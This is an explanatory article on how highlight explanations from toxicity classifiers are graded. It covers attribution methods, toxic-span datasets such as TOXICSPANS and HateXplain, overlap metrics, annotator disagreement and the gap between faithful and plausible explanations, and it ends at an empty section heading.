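# Toxic Span Overlap and Human Preference as Measures of Explanation Quality in Text Classifiers

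## Why toxicity classifiers highlight words, and what a good highlight could mean

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters work this way, and so do the systems that online platforms use to find abusive comments. A toxicity classifier gives a comment a score, usually between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it picks the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. The score comes without a reason, so some classifiers also provide a highlight explanation, which marks the words that supposedly drove the prediction. Researchers disagree about how to tell a good highlight from a bad one.

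### What goes in and what comes out

Perspective API, launched in 2017 by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, has been the standard toxicity classifier for most of the past decade. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the system scores a short text without information about the surrounding conversation, the writer or the person addressed. They also warn against overinterpreting the score, since 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the comment is twice as bad as one at 0.4. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026.

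Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. But much of the research on highlights uses hate speech datasets, especially HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab in which annotators marked the words that justified their labels.

A classifier works on tokens, the units into which software first cuts a text. A token can be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word, since many current models split unfamiliar words into pieces already in their vocabulary. A toxicity score, and therefore a highlight, can fall on a fragment. *ToxCCIn* (Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021), a paper on toxicity classifiers with built-in explanations, describes a comment that called a politician "magnificient" (sic). The classifier gave the fragment "nt" a toxicity of 0.979, perhaps because "ignorant" and "arrogant"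 end in the same letters.

### Where the scores come from

To make a highlight, a program starts with an attribution score for each token, a number for how much that token influenced the prediction. It then shades the few tokens with the highest scores, or every token above a cut-off.

With logistic regression, an older and simpler kind of classifier, the scores come free. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the calculation. Training gives every feature $x_i$ of the text a weight $w_i$, positive if the feature is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against. The classifier adds up the weighted features and a constant $b$, then squeezes the sum into a probability:

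$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In a basic toxicity classifier the features are words, with $x_i = 1$ if the word occurs in the post. Xiang and colleagues give "We need to tax the clueless, irresponsible idiots" as a sample of a toxic comment. Suppose the weights are 2.4 for "idiots", 1.1 for "clueless", 0.6 for "irresponsible", −0.2 for "tax" and zero for the rest, with a constant of −1.8 (all invented numbers). The sum is 2.1 and the probability of toxicity is 0.89. Without "idiots" the sum falls to −0.3 and the probability to 0.43, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. Explaining this classifier's output requires no theory of explanation, because each word's contribution is a term in the sum. But "idiots" carries the same weight in every post, including one that quotes an insult to object to it.

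A transformer such as BERT has no such list of weights. It is a neural network that turns each token into a long string of numbers, which each layer recalculates using the surrounding tokens. By the last layer, the numbers for "idiots" depend on the whole sentence. The model usually calculates the label from the numbers at one special position, and none of the numbers it computes is the weight of a particular word. Anyone who wants attribution scores has to build them into the model or compute them afterwards.

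Xiang and colleagues built highlights into the classifier itself. Their version of BERT gives every token a toxicity score and uses the highest one as the score of the whole post, on the assumption that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic part. The highlighted token is therefore the one whose score becomes the output, but that score may depend on other words. Their classifier wrongly flagged the sentence "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man", with "brown" as the top token at 0.527. When the researchers replaced "suspect" with "mom", the score of "brown" fell to 0.141, and with "scammer" it rose to 0.972. "Brown" had the highest score in every variant they tried, so highlighting it alone would hide the fact that the noun they changed decided whether the sentence was flagged.

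Another built-in source of highlights is attention, the numbers in a transformer that govern how much each token draws on the others. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier trained to concentrate its attention on words that people had marked. As the researchers gave this goal more weight in training, agreement between the model's highlights and people's marks rose from 0.122 to 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1, while classification performance stayed stable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on evaluating explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already warned that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to test. They gave attention as an example of a mechanism that had been considered inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on it.

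The alternative is to probe the classifier from outside without changing it. LIME, a widely used method, hides different combinations of words in a post, records the classifier's output each time and fits a small linear model that approximates the classifier around that post. The model's weights are the attribution scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which scores a word by its average effect on the output across all combinations of the other words. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews known weaknesses of both methods. LIME's scores need not add up to the output they are meant to explain. For SHAP, the number of combinations grows exponentially, past a million for a comment of 20 words, and there is no agreed way to "remove" a word from a sentence.

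Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the numbers that represent a token change slightly. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by those numbers. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

These methods often highlight different words. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the word rankings from LIME, attention and the two gradient methods, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention and gradient × input agreed most, at about 0.45. LIME's correlations with the other methods were near zero or negative. The researchers attribute this to LIME scoring whole words while the others score word fragments.

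### Who wants the explanation

Moderators are one audience for highlights, and they check posts that software or other users have flagged, at a rate of a few per minute. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help them. Twenty-five professional moderators from Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the general rule the post had supposedly broken, and a third with tagged spans. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The general rule made no difference to speed, but the tagged spans saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no loss of accuracy.

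In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tagged spans, though only 36% had become measurably faster with them. The tags came from human annotators because the best available model was too unreliable, and the researchers deliberately made 10% of the explanations wrong. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of mostly correct, labelled highlights, not how much time a classifier's own highlights would save. Bad highlights could also do harm. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that wrong explanations can persuade annotators to change their minds about whether a post is hateful.

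Users have a different need, which is to know why their posts were removed. Patel (2024), in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, notes that many complain of removals without a clear explanation and cannot tell what triggered them. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to send a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict a user's content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement must include the grounds for the decision and the facts behind it. The FAQ does not list highlighted words among the required contents, but a user who wants to argue that the software misread a joke has a much better chance if they know which words triggered the removal.

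Developers want highlights so they can find a classifier's faults. For the "brown" sentence, the label alone would have shown the researchers only that the classifier had made a mistake. The highlight showed them where to start swapping words.

### Faithful and plausible

These audiences do not all need the same thing from a highlight, and the literature describes the difference in terms of faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

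An explanation can accurately show how a classifier reached its score without giving a reason that people would accept. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Suppose a logistic regression did the same because it had learned a large weight for "gay". Highlighting "gay" would accurately show what produced the score, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason for calling the sentence toxic.

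Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces one for each of a model's decisions. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. A highlighter trained on words that people mark could go wrong in the same way. If the classifier flagged a post because of the word "gay" but the highlighter shaded "idiot" instead, the reader would be satisfied and wouldn't notice the classifier's mistake.

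When a classifier relies on the same words that a sensible person would, one highlight can be both faithful and plausible. The faithful highlight and the plausible one differ when the classifier has gone wrong, which is when a developer or a user appealing a decision most needs to know what the classifier relied on. But a moderator who only has to decide whether a post breaks the rules may be well served by a highlight on its worst words, whatever the classifier did, provided nobody presents it as the classifier's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

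Xiang and colleagues favor plausibility. They count a model as interpretable if it can pick out words that people would consider a reasonable justification for its decision. This standard has a limit for any method of scoring words, because some posts are toxic through sarcasm or insinuation and contain no offending word to highlight. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), which studies explanations that language models write in sentences, goes further and argues that selected parts of a text often cannot express what makes it toxic.

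### Three ways to grade a highlight

The easiest way to grade highlights is to measure how much they overlap with words that annotators have marked. Many papers call the result "plausibility", including *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (October 2026). The name is a little generous, because these tests use overlap as a proxy for whether people find a highlight convincing, without asking anyone to judge it.

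Automatic tests on the model aim to measure faithfulness instead. The simplest test deletes the highlighted words and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls, since removing words that mattered should lower it. In the third method, people see two classifiers' highlights for the same post and pick the better explanation.

The first two can rank the same highlights differently. On HateXplain, when Qureshi and colleagues shaded every word above a cut-off, attention had the best overlap with human marks (0.60, against 0.44 for integrated gradients), but deleting the words chosen by integrated gradients reduced the classifier's confidence more (0.74 against 0.60). They had trained a separate classifier for each method, so the figures don't show which method is better in general. Muscato and colleagues report a sharper reversal among ten differently trained configurations on the same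 dataset. The configuration whose highlights caused the largest fall in confidence when deleted had the second-lowest overlap score, 0.141, compared with 0.557 for the best.

Neither study asked people to choose between explanations, as Xiang and colleagues had in 2021. They first scored their highlights by overlap with annotated toxic spans. They found that measure insufficient because the annotators had not marked the spans as explanations, so they then asked people to compare the highlights of two classifiers and pick the better explanation.

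## How toxic spans are labelled and how overlap with them is scored

Researchers score a highlight by its overlap with an answer key, called the gold spans. Xiang and colleagues took theirs from a 2021 competition in the SemEval series, where teams build software for the same language task and test it on the same data. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers made the key and how 91 teams scored against it. A year later, the organisers and one more researcher published TOXICSPANS, a set of about 11,000 posts that partly overlaps with the competition's. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) documents it. HateXplain is the other widely used key, and its annotators had a different task.

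### Marking posts that other people had judged

The competition's comments came from Civil Comments, a start-up that had readers moderate one another's comments on news sites. After it closed in 2017, its founders worked with Jigsaw to release more than two million comments, and crowd workers rated them for toxicity. About 30,000 were rated toxic by a majority of at least three raters. The span annotators worked only on these comments, so they had to find the words that had led other people to rate a comment toxic.

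Annotators were told that a majority had already judged the comments toxic, and were asked "what parts of the comments are responsible for this". They highlighted each stretch of text and chose a type for it, such as insult or threat. The types mainly served to get annotators thinking, and the organisers later merged them into one. Annotators could also tick a box for "not toxic", or another if the whole comment would need highlighting. If they ticked either box, they were supposed to leave the text unmarked.

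In the TOXICSPANS paper, Pavlopoulos and colleagues word the request differently, reporting that they asked annotators to highlight anything that met a definition of toxicity almost identical to Perspective API's. The difference could matter because someone looking for what is "responsible" for a verdict may stop at the first word that settles it, while someone marking everything that fits a definition should continue to the end. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguish sufficient marks, which are enough to support the label, from comprehensive marks, which cover all the evidence for it. If an annotator's marks are only sufficient, a highlight can lose points for a word that the annotator would have accepted but didn't mark.

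Software then combined the marks by majority vote, adding a character to the gold spans only if more than half of the post's annotators had highlighted it. TOXICSPANS had three annotators per post. Sources differ on the competition data. Xiang and colleagues give three annotators per post, while the organisers report that they aimed for seven and ended up with between two and seven.

Suppose three annotators label an invented comment, "Only an idiot would trust that clown of a mayor". The first marks "idiot", the second marks "idiot" and "clown", and the third marks "Only an idiot". The vote keeps only "idiot", so the gold span leaves out the second annotator's "clown". If instead the first marks only "idiot", the second marks only "clown", and the third ticks the box for the whole comment, no character gets two votes. The gold span is then empty, although all three annotators thought the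 comment toxic and two of them marked a word.

### How far annotators agreed

Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For TOXICSPANS, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had five annotators mark 87 randomly chosen posts that at least half of the original raters had found toxic. Only 51 of the posts were judged toxic by most of the new annotators, and only 31 by all five.

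Kappa for the marked characters was 0.65 on the 31 unanimous posts, 0.55 on the 51 and 0.48 on all 87. People who agreed that a post was toxic therefore agreed reasonably well about which parts were toxic. Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether a post contained anything to mark. For the competition data, the organisers report 0.61 on a first sample of 35 posts and values above 0.55 on later samples of up to 1,000.

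These figures are lower than the kappas of between 0.62 and 0.85 that DeYoung and colleagues report for rationales in film reviews, fact-checking and reading comprehension. Kappa is a strict measure for toxic spans, though, because it discounts agreement expected by chance, and that agreement is high when most characters in a comment are unmarked. The gold spans cover less than half of the text in nearly all TOXICSPANS posts, and less than a fifth in the vast majority.

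### Posts with an empty key

About 5,000 of the 11,000 posts in TOXICSPANS have no gold span. Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute this partly to the majority vote and partly to posts whose toxicity lies in the message as a whole. Their example is a complaint about "Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture", which contains no insulting word.

The competition data has far fewer empty posts. Xiang and colleagues counted 528 in what they describe as a release of 10,000. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) reports that 6.1% of the training posts, 6.2% of a small development set and 19.7% of the test posts are empty. The training and development posts together account for about 527 of these, so the count of 528 probably leaves out the test set.

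A post can end up with no toxic span in the merged key because annotators considered the whole post toxic, because most thought it harmless, or because they marked different words. Xiang and colleagues give the first explanation. TOXICSPANS includes each annotator's marks and ticked boxes, so a researcher could separate these cases, but the standard score uses only the merged key, which does not distinguish them.

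For some posts, the lack of a gold span is hard to justify on any of these grounds. Examples include "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove", from the competition's test set, and a TOXICSPANS post proposing a tax "on stupid ideas like yours". Teams in the competition also found toxic words that annotators had missed, harmless words that annotators had marked, and comments where the gold spans covered only one of two occurrences of the same insult.

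### Justifying a label in HateXplain

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked three crowd workers to label each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If a majority called a post hateful or offensive, annotators then highlighted the words that could justify the label. Each highlighted post has two or three sets of marks. Mathew and colleagues wanted people to explain their own decisions, but they say in a footnote that they could not always get the original annotator to do the highlighting, so some of the marks justify someone else's label.

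It matters whether the same person labels a text and marks the evidence for that label. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let annotators choose a label before marking evidence for it, because people are prone to error when they explain other people's choices. The competition's annotators had to mark evidence for labels chosen by other people, although they could tick a box to reject a label.

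HateXplain's highlights also differ from the competition's gold spans. Its annotators highlighted an average of 5.5 tokens in posts averaging 23. In the competition's training data, most gold spans are a single word, and the most common are plain insults. Xiang and colleagues counted "stupid" 1,085 times and "idiot" 572 times in the gold spans. HateXplain annotators often marked the group under attack as well, and "white" is one of the three most frequent content words in their highlights of offensive posts.

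Muscato and colleagues quote a HateXplain post that calls supporters of immigration "idiot liberal progressives". All three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", but only one marked "idiot", so a majority vote would exclude it. Annotators in the SemEval competition might well have marked only "idiot".

The toxic spans marked in HateXplain and TOXICSPANS have little vocabulary in common. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested a program that highlights any word found in HateXplain's marked spans. On TOXICSPANS it scored 10.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, barely above the 7.3 scored by random highlighting. The same method scored 41.0 when it used words from the marked spans in TOXICSPANS's own training posts.

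A newer method partly automates span labelling. *ToxiTrace* (2026), a paper on Chinese toxicity detection, extracts the stretches of text with the highest attribution scores from a classifier, then uses a large language model to correct their boundaries and find other spans. This provides span labels for datasets that have only toxic and non-toxic labels. But if researchers used such spans to grade highlights, the grades would favour classifiers similar to the one that produced the initial spans.

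### The overlap formulas

The competition scored highlights by character. Let $A$ be the set of characters that a program highlights in a post and $G$ the set of characters in the gold spans. Precision $P$ is the share of the highlight that is in the key, and recall $R$ is the share of the key that the highlight covers. F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

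A program's overall score is its average F1 across all test posts, often multiplied by 100. Token F1 uses the same formula but counts tokens instead of characters.

If the gold span in the comment about the mayor is "idiot", a highlight on "idiot" alone has an F1 of 1. A highlight on "idiot", "clown" and "mayor" covers 15 characters, 5 of them in the gold span, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. A highlight on "mayor" alone scores 0, even if that word made the classifier flag the comment, because the formula only compares the highlight with the gold span. The score also depends on who marked the gold span. If it came from the annotator who marked both "idiot" and "clown", the three-word highlight would score 0.8.

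Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the shared part by everything that either side marked:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|}$$

Researchers rarely report raw IoU. DeYoung and colleagues, who borrowed the measure from computer vision, compare spans one at a time. They count a highlighted span as a match if its IoU with some gold span is above 0.5, then calculate an F1 score from the matches. Jakobsen and colleagues also report a measure called IoU-F1, but they compare all the highlighted words in a post with all the marked words at once. The post scores 1 if the IoU is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

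These two versions can grade the same highlight very differently, as the mayor comment shows:

| Highlighted text | Character F1 | Token F1 | Raw IoU (tokens) | IoU-F1, span by span | IoU-F1, whole post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "idiot", "clown" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| "idiot", "clown", "mayor" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Only an idiot" | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
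| "mayor" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding "mayor" to "idiot" and "clown" lowers the score by 0.17 in one version of IoU-F1 and to zero in the other. Muscato and colleagues give another definition in their appendix, $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, which is algebraically equal to token F1. Since their results for IoU-F1 and token F1 differ widely, their IoU-F1 figures presumably come from the version with a 0.5 threshold, which the main text describes.

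F1 and IoU require a cut-off that turns attribution scores into a definite highlight. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) doesn't require choosing one. It is calculated by lowering the cut-off step by step, recording precision and recall at each step, and measuring the area under the resulting curve. AUPRC therefore measures how well the scores rank the words. If "idiot" has the highest score in the mayor comment, AUPRC is 1, even if "clown" and "mayor" score so close behind that any sensible cut-off would shade all three. The shading a moderator sees may therefore be worse than the ranking.

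The measures can give very different scores. On HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues used attention scores from a BERT classifier and got an AUPRC of 0.778, a token F1 of 0.497 and an IoU-F1 of 0.130. Some of the gap is probably due to their cut-off, since they highlighted exactly five tokens in every post, about the average number that annotators had marked. If an annotator marked only one word, the best possible five-token highlight has a precision of 1/5 and a token F1 of 1/3.

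### When the right answer is no highlight

F1 is undefined when a post has no gold span, because recall would require dividing by zero. For these posts, the competition gave a program a score of 1 for highlighting nothing and 0 for highlighting anything. TOXICSPANS uses the same rule.

A program that never highlights a word gets full marks on every post with no labelled toxic span. It would score about 20 out of 100 on the competition's test set and about 45 on TOXICSPANS. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable, and a score of 49 on TOXICSPANS is only slightly better than a program would get by highlighting nothing.

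The rule also makes much of the scoring all-or-nothing. The best model in the TOXICSPANS paper was SpanBERT, a variant of BERT pre-trained to predict stretches of text, which scored 63.0. Pavlopoulos and colleagues examined its errors on 1,001 test posts and found three main types, covering 418 posts. SpanBERT highlighted nothing in 217 posts that had a gold span and highlighted something in 173 that had none, and all 390 of these posts scored zero. In the other 28, it highlighted too little or too much.

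Many of the 173 would not look like errors to a reader. For example, SpanBERT highlighted "stupid" in the post about taxing stupid ideas, but scored zero because the answer key contained no toxic spans for that post.

### What earns a high score

The competition's test posts were all supposed to be toxic, so teams never had to decide whether a post was toxic or explain how a classifier had decided. Most teams trained a model on the gold spans to predict which characters annotators would mark. The winners combined three such models and scored 70.83.

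One baseline was a list of words that the winning team compiled from the training data. These words appear often inside gold spans and seldom outside them, and the program highlights them wherever they occur, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The baseline scored 64.98, less than six points below the winner, and its precision was higher.

Some teams did try to explain a classifier, which they had trained only on posts labelled toxic or non-toxic. The best of these attempts, SHAP on a BERT classifier, scored 59.87. So the only entries that attempted what a highlight explanation is for all did worse than the word list:

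| What produced the highlights | F1 on the competition's test set |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 12.22 |
| Nothing highlighted | about 20 |
| Attention in an LSTM classifier (best of two attempts) | 50.07 |
| LIME on a logistic regression | 58.88 |
| SHAP on a BERT classifier | 59.87 |
| Word list | 64.98 |
| Median team | 67.58 |
| Winning team | 70.83 |

An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word.

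The comparison isn't entirely fair to the classifiers, because the list comes from the annotators' marks on other posts, while the classifiers learned only from labels on whole posts. That is also a reason to be careful with the score, since a program gains several points from information about these annotators' habits, and those points don't measure how well it explains a decision.

The word list did well partly because the gold spans are so repetitive. In TOXICSPANS, a cruder list of every word found in a gold span scored 41.0, while models trained on the spans scored between 58.9 and 63.0. Pavlopoulos and colleagues conclude that whether a word is toxic depends on its context. That is surely true to some degree, but posts with no gold span also contribute to the gap, because a list that always highlights "stupid" scores zero on any of them that contain the word.

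A more accurate classifier does not necessarily get a higher overlap score. For TOXICSPANS, the researchers trained two classifiers on whole-post labels and highlighted the words that received the most attention. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic post above a random non-toxic one. BERT reached 96.1%, compared with 90.9% for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads in both directions. But BERT's highlights had a lower overlap score, 49.1 compared with 57.7.

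BERT's low span score may reflect the way its highlights were extracted more than the words it relied on. Its attention scores were an average over many attention components in the last layer, while the BiLSTM had a simpler, purpose-built attention layer. Within one type of model, accuracy and overlap did rise together. When the researchers gave the BiLSTM 80,000 more training posts, its AUC rose to 94.2% and its span score to 58.8.

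Schouten and colleagues trained models on the competition data and tested them on HateXplain, then did the reverse, to see how scores change when the gold spans come from a different dataset. They measured both with the competition's F1 on toxic posts. When the training and test posts came from the same dataset, BERT models trained on the gold spans scored highest, with 64.4 on the competition data and 74.9 on HateXplain. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the best BERT model scored 42.8 on HateXplain and 27.5 on the competition data. Lists of abusive words that other researchers had compiled without either dataset scored 47.4 and 46.1.

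Word lists built from the training spans did worst when the datasets were swapped, scoring 24.6 and 13.6. A program that highlighted nothing would score higher than 13.6. On average, methods that explained a classifier kept 62% of their original score, compared with 50% for the BERT models trained on spans and 34% for the word lists. Much of what raises a score on one dataset is evidently specific to that dataset.

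Schouten and colleagues also read 450 of the cross-dataset errors and considered the gold label doubtful in 40.9% of the HateXplain errors and 23.5% of the competition ones. These are the researchers' own judgements on a sample of errors only, so they don't show how many labels are wrong overall. They do suggest that a program should have kept a sizeable part of the points it loses.

General-purpose language models had similar trouble in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025). The far smaller SpanBERT beat all of them at finding toxic spans, though GPT-4o came close and the others did much worse. Step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results and usually made the models highlight more words less precisely. Newer models have since replaced these, but GPT-4o was already almost as good as SpanBERT at recognising an insult. The gap more likely arose because a general-purpose model has no information about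 how sparingly a particular group of annotators highlighted words.

### Different annotators, different measures

On HateXplain, two annotators' marks on the same post have an average IoU of only 0.35, according to Muscato and colleagues. That is below the 0.5 that a program needs for a match, so one annotator's marks typically wouldn't count as a match for another's. An IoU of 0.35 corresponds to a token F1 of roughly 0.52, while the best model in the same study reached 0.681. But the model was scored against the majority vote, which smooths out differences between individual annotators, so its higher score doesn't make it a better judge than they are. Two experts marked a Portuguese dataset of comments about Brazilian politicians, and their agreement was much higher, at 0.67.

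People can disagree even when they only have to rate a finished highlight. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate one model's highlights on 40 posts. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two of them rated the plausibility of the highlight 4 out of 5, and the others rated it 3, 2 and 1.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. Muscato and colleagues trained several variants of a model that first learns to predict annotators' marks and then learns to classify. One variant learned from words that a majority had marked, and another from words that any annotator had marked. On HateXplain they scored as follows:

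| Training marks | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words marked by a majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| Words marked by anyone | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |

The second variant agrees with people far better than the first on IoU-F1, far worse on AUPRC, and about equally well on token F1. The reference labels differ slightly, which may account for some of the reversal. IoU-F1 and token F1 use the majority vote, while AUPRC in this study takes account of how many annotators marked each word.

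Across all ten configurations on HateXplain, the correlation between IoU-F1 and AUPRC was 0.01, so knowing one score would not help predict the other. The correlation between token F1 and AUPRC was 0.50. On the Portuguese data, the same two correlations were 0.35 and 0.65, respectively. Ten configurations are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but enough to show that the measures are not interchangeable.

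Small differences in IoU-F1 also deserve little weight. The highest score on HateXplain, 0.557, came from a model that learned from what the paper describes as randomly sampled tokens. It is unclear whether these were sampled from the whole post or only from words that someone had marked. Either way, an otherwise identical model that learned from the majority's marks scored lower, at 0.539.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating the majority vote as the only answer key. One alternative is to weight each word by the share of annotators who marked it. In the mayor comment, "idiot" would then have a weight of 1 and "clown" a weight of 1/3, and a highlight that included "clown" could get partial credit.

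A weighted key still depends on who the annotators are. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited six groups of annotators, younger and older adults who were Black, Latino or white, to label texts and mark the evidence for their labels. They then compared these marks with highlights from 16 language models, using only texts that all six groups had labelled the same way. The models' highlights generally matched older and white annotators best. For gradient-based highlights, the researchers report an average gap of 0.054 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups, on a mean token F1 of 0.29. Larger models were better than smaller ones at predicting the labels but mostly matched people's marks less well.

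The study used product and film reviews and common-sense questions, so it does not show that the same groups would be better matched on toxic comments. The pattern was also weaker on the common-sense questions. But groups can be expected to disagree at least as much about toxicity, and a majority vote hides that disagreement. TOXICSPANS drew its annotators mostly from Venezuela and the United States. Pavlopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their majority vote may ignore the views of minorities, and they published every annotator's marks under a pseudonym so that others can combine the marks by a different rule.

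## The argument that labelled spans are not the classifier's reasons

Choosing annotators more carefully, or weighting their marks, would give a fairer picture of what people find toxic. Some critics of span overlap think that this is the wrong thing to compare an explanation with, however well researchers measure it. Their argument has three premises:

1. A span label records which words people hold responsible for a post's toxicity.
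2. A classifier can reach the same verdict from other features of the post.
3. An explanation should be graded on whether it gives the classifier's reasons.

They conclude that overlap does not grade explanations.

That conclusion goes further than the premises support. A classifier that can use other features may rarely do so, in which case overlap would be a rough but usable guide to its reasons. The argument is also a weak objection to researchers who only want highlights that people will accept. The value of overlap therefore depends on how often classifiers rely on words outside the labelled spans, and on what the highlights are for.

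### From the system's reasons to the post's toxicity

It is easy to shift from a classifier's reasons to people's reasons without noticing, as the SemEval competition paper does in its opening paragraph. Pavlopoulos and colleagues begin with human moderators, who could work faster if software highlighted the "spans of the posts that made the system classify the posts as toxic". Which spans those are depends on the system. Two sentences later, they describe the competition's task as finding "spans that were responsible for the toxicity of the posts", which are the same whichever classifier flagged the post.

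The organisers call their task a first step, and it may be enough for one of the benefits they mention. They expect highlights to help moderators find the objectionable part of a long post, and for that the highlights only need to mark words that people object to. But they also expect highlights to help moderators approve or reject the system's decisions, and a moderator who suspects that the system has made a mistake needs to know what it responded to.

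The paper suggests that future competitions could have teams classify posts as well and mark spans only in the posts they classify as toxic. That would bring a classifier back into the task, but it would not connect the two outputs, because a team could use one model to classify posts and an unrelated one to mark spans.

The marked words may not even be what led people to their own verdicts. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites findings from cognitive science that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In some experiments, people gave convincing reasons for a choice even though the researchers had secretly switched its outcome. The competition's annotators were also explaining verdicts that other people had reached. Spans may still record which words people *hold* responsible, but high overlap shows only agreement with people's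 justifications, not that a model reasons as people do.

### The same answer from other evidence

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, list three mistakes researchers make when they evaluate highlights. The first is to assume that a neural network makes decisions the way people do. To show that it may not, they trained a BERT model on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, each with a passage and a choice of answers. The model chose the right answer 65.7% of the time.

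The researchers then replaced every question with a blank. The model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the items, including 68.4% of those it had answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had got wrong. In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. The model had answered 65.7% of items correctly with the question, so it chose the right answer both with and without the question on about 45% of all items (65.7% × 68.4%). Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

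People marking the evidence for an answer would usually treat the question as essential. A highlight that left out the question would differ from theirs, but it might describe this model accurately. Ju and colleagues conclude that human annotations are not a proper ground truth for attribution scores.

The experiment shows that the model could often do without the question, but not that it did not use the question when it had one. It may have used clues from both the question and the passage, even if either would have been enough. People could probably guess some of the items too, if only one of the options fits the passage. Toxic comments also pose a different kind of problem, because most gold spans in the competition are plain insults such as "idiot". These are strong evidence for people and classifiers alike, so a toxicity classifier has less need for other clues.

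Xiang and colleagues offer evidence from toxicity detection itself, with the sentence their classifier wrongly flagged, "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man". Besides swapping the noun "suspect", they tried removing "never", to check whether the negation was to blame:

| Version of the sentence | Score of "brown" |
|---|---|
| "mom" instead of "suspect" | 0.141 |
| "girl" instead of "suspect" | 0.334 |
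| Original | 0.527 |
| "prisoner" instead of "suspect" | 0.717 |
| "never" removed | 0.762 |
| "scammer" instead of "suspect" | 0.972 |

"Brown" is the top token in all six versions, so its score is also the sentence's score. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag four of the six. If annotators had considered the "scammer" version toxic and marked "brown", a highlight on "brown" would have perfect overlap but omit the noun that raised the score from 0.141 to 0.972.

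This example is a single sentence, which the researchers examined because the classifier had got it wrong. They think such errors may be rare, and that the same sensitivity to context may help the classifier recognise toxic words it has not seen before. The argument also needs a classifier that agrees with people about a toxic post but for different reasons, and neither study provides one. Ju and colleagues found correct answers that don't depend on the expected evidence, but in another task, while the toxicity classifier that Xiang and colleagues found to be influenced by an innocent noun gave the wrong verdict. A toxicity classifier can rely on words people would not mark, but these two experiments give no estimate of how often this happens.

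### Two different complaints about overlap

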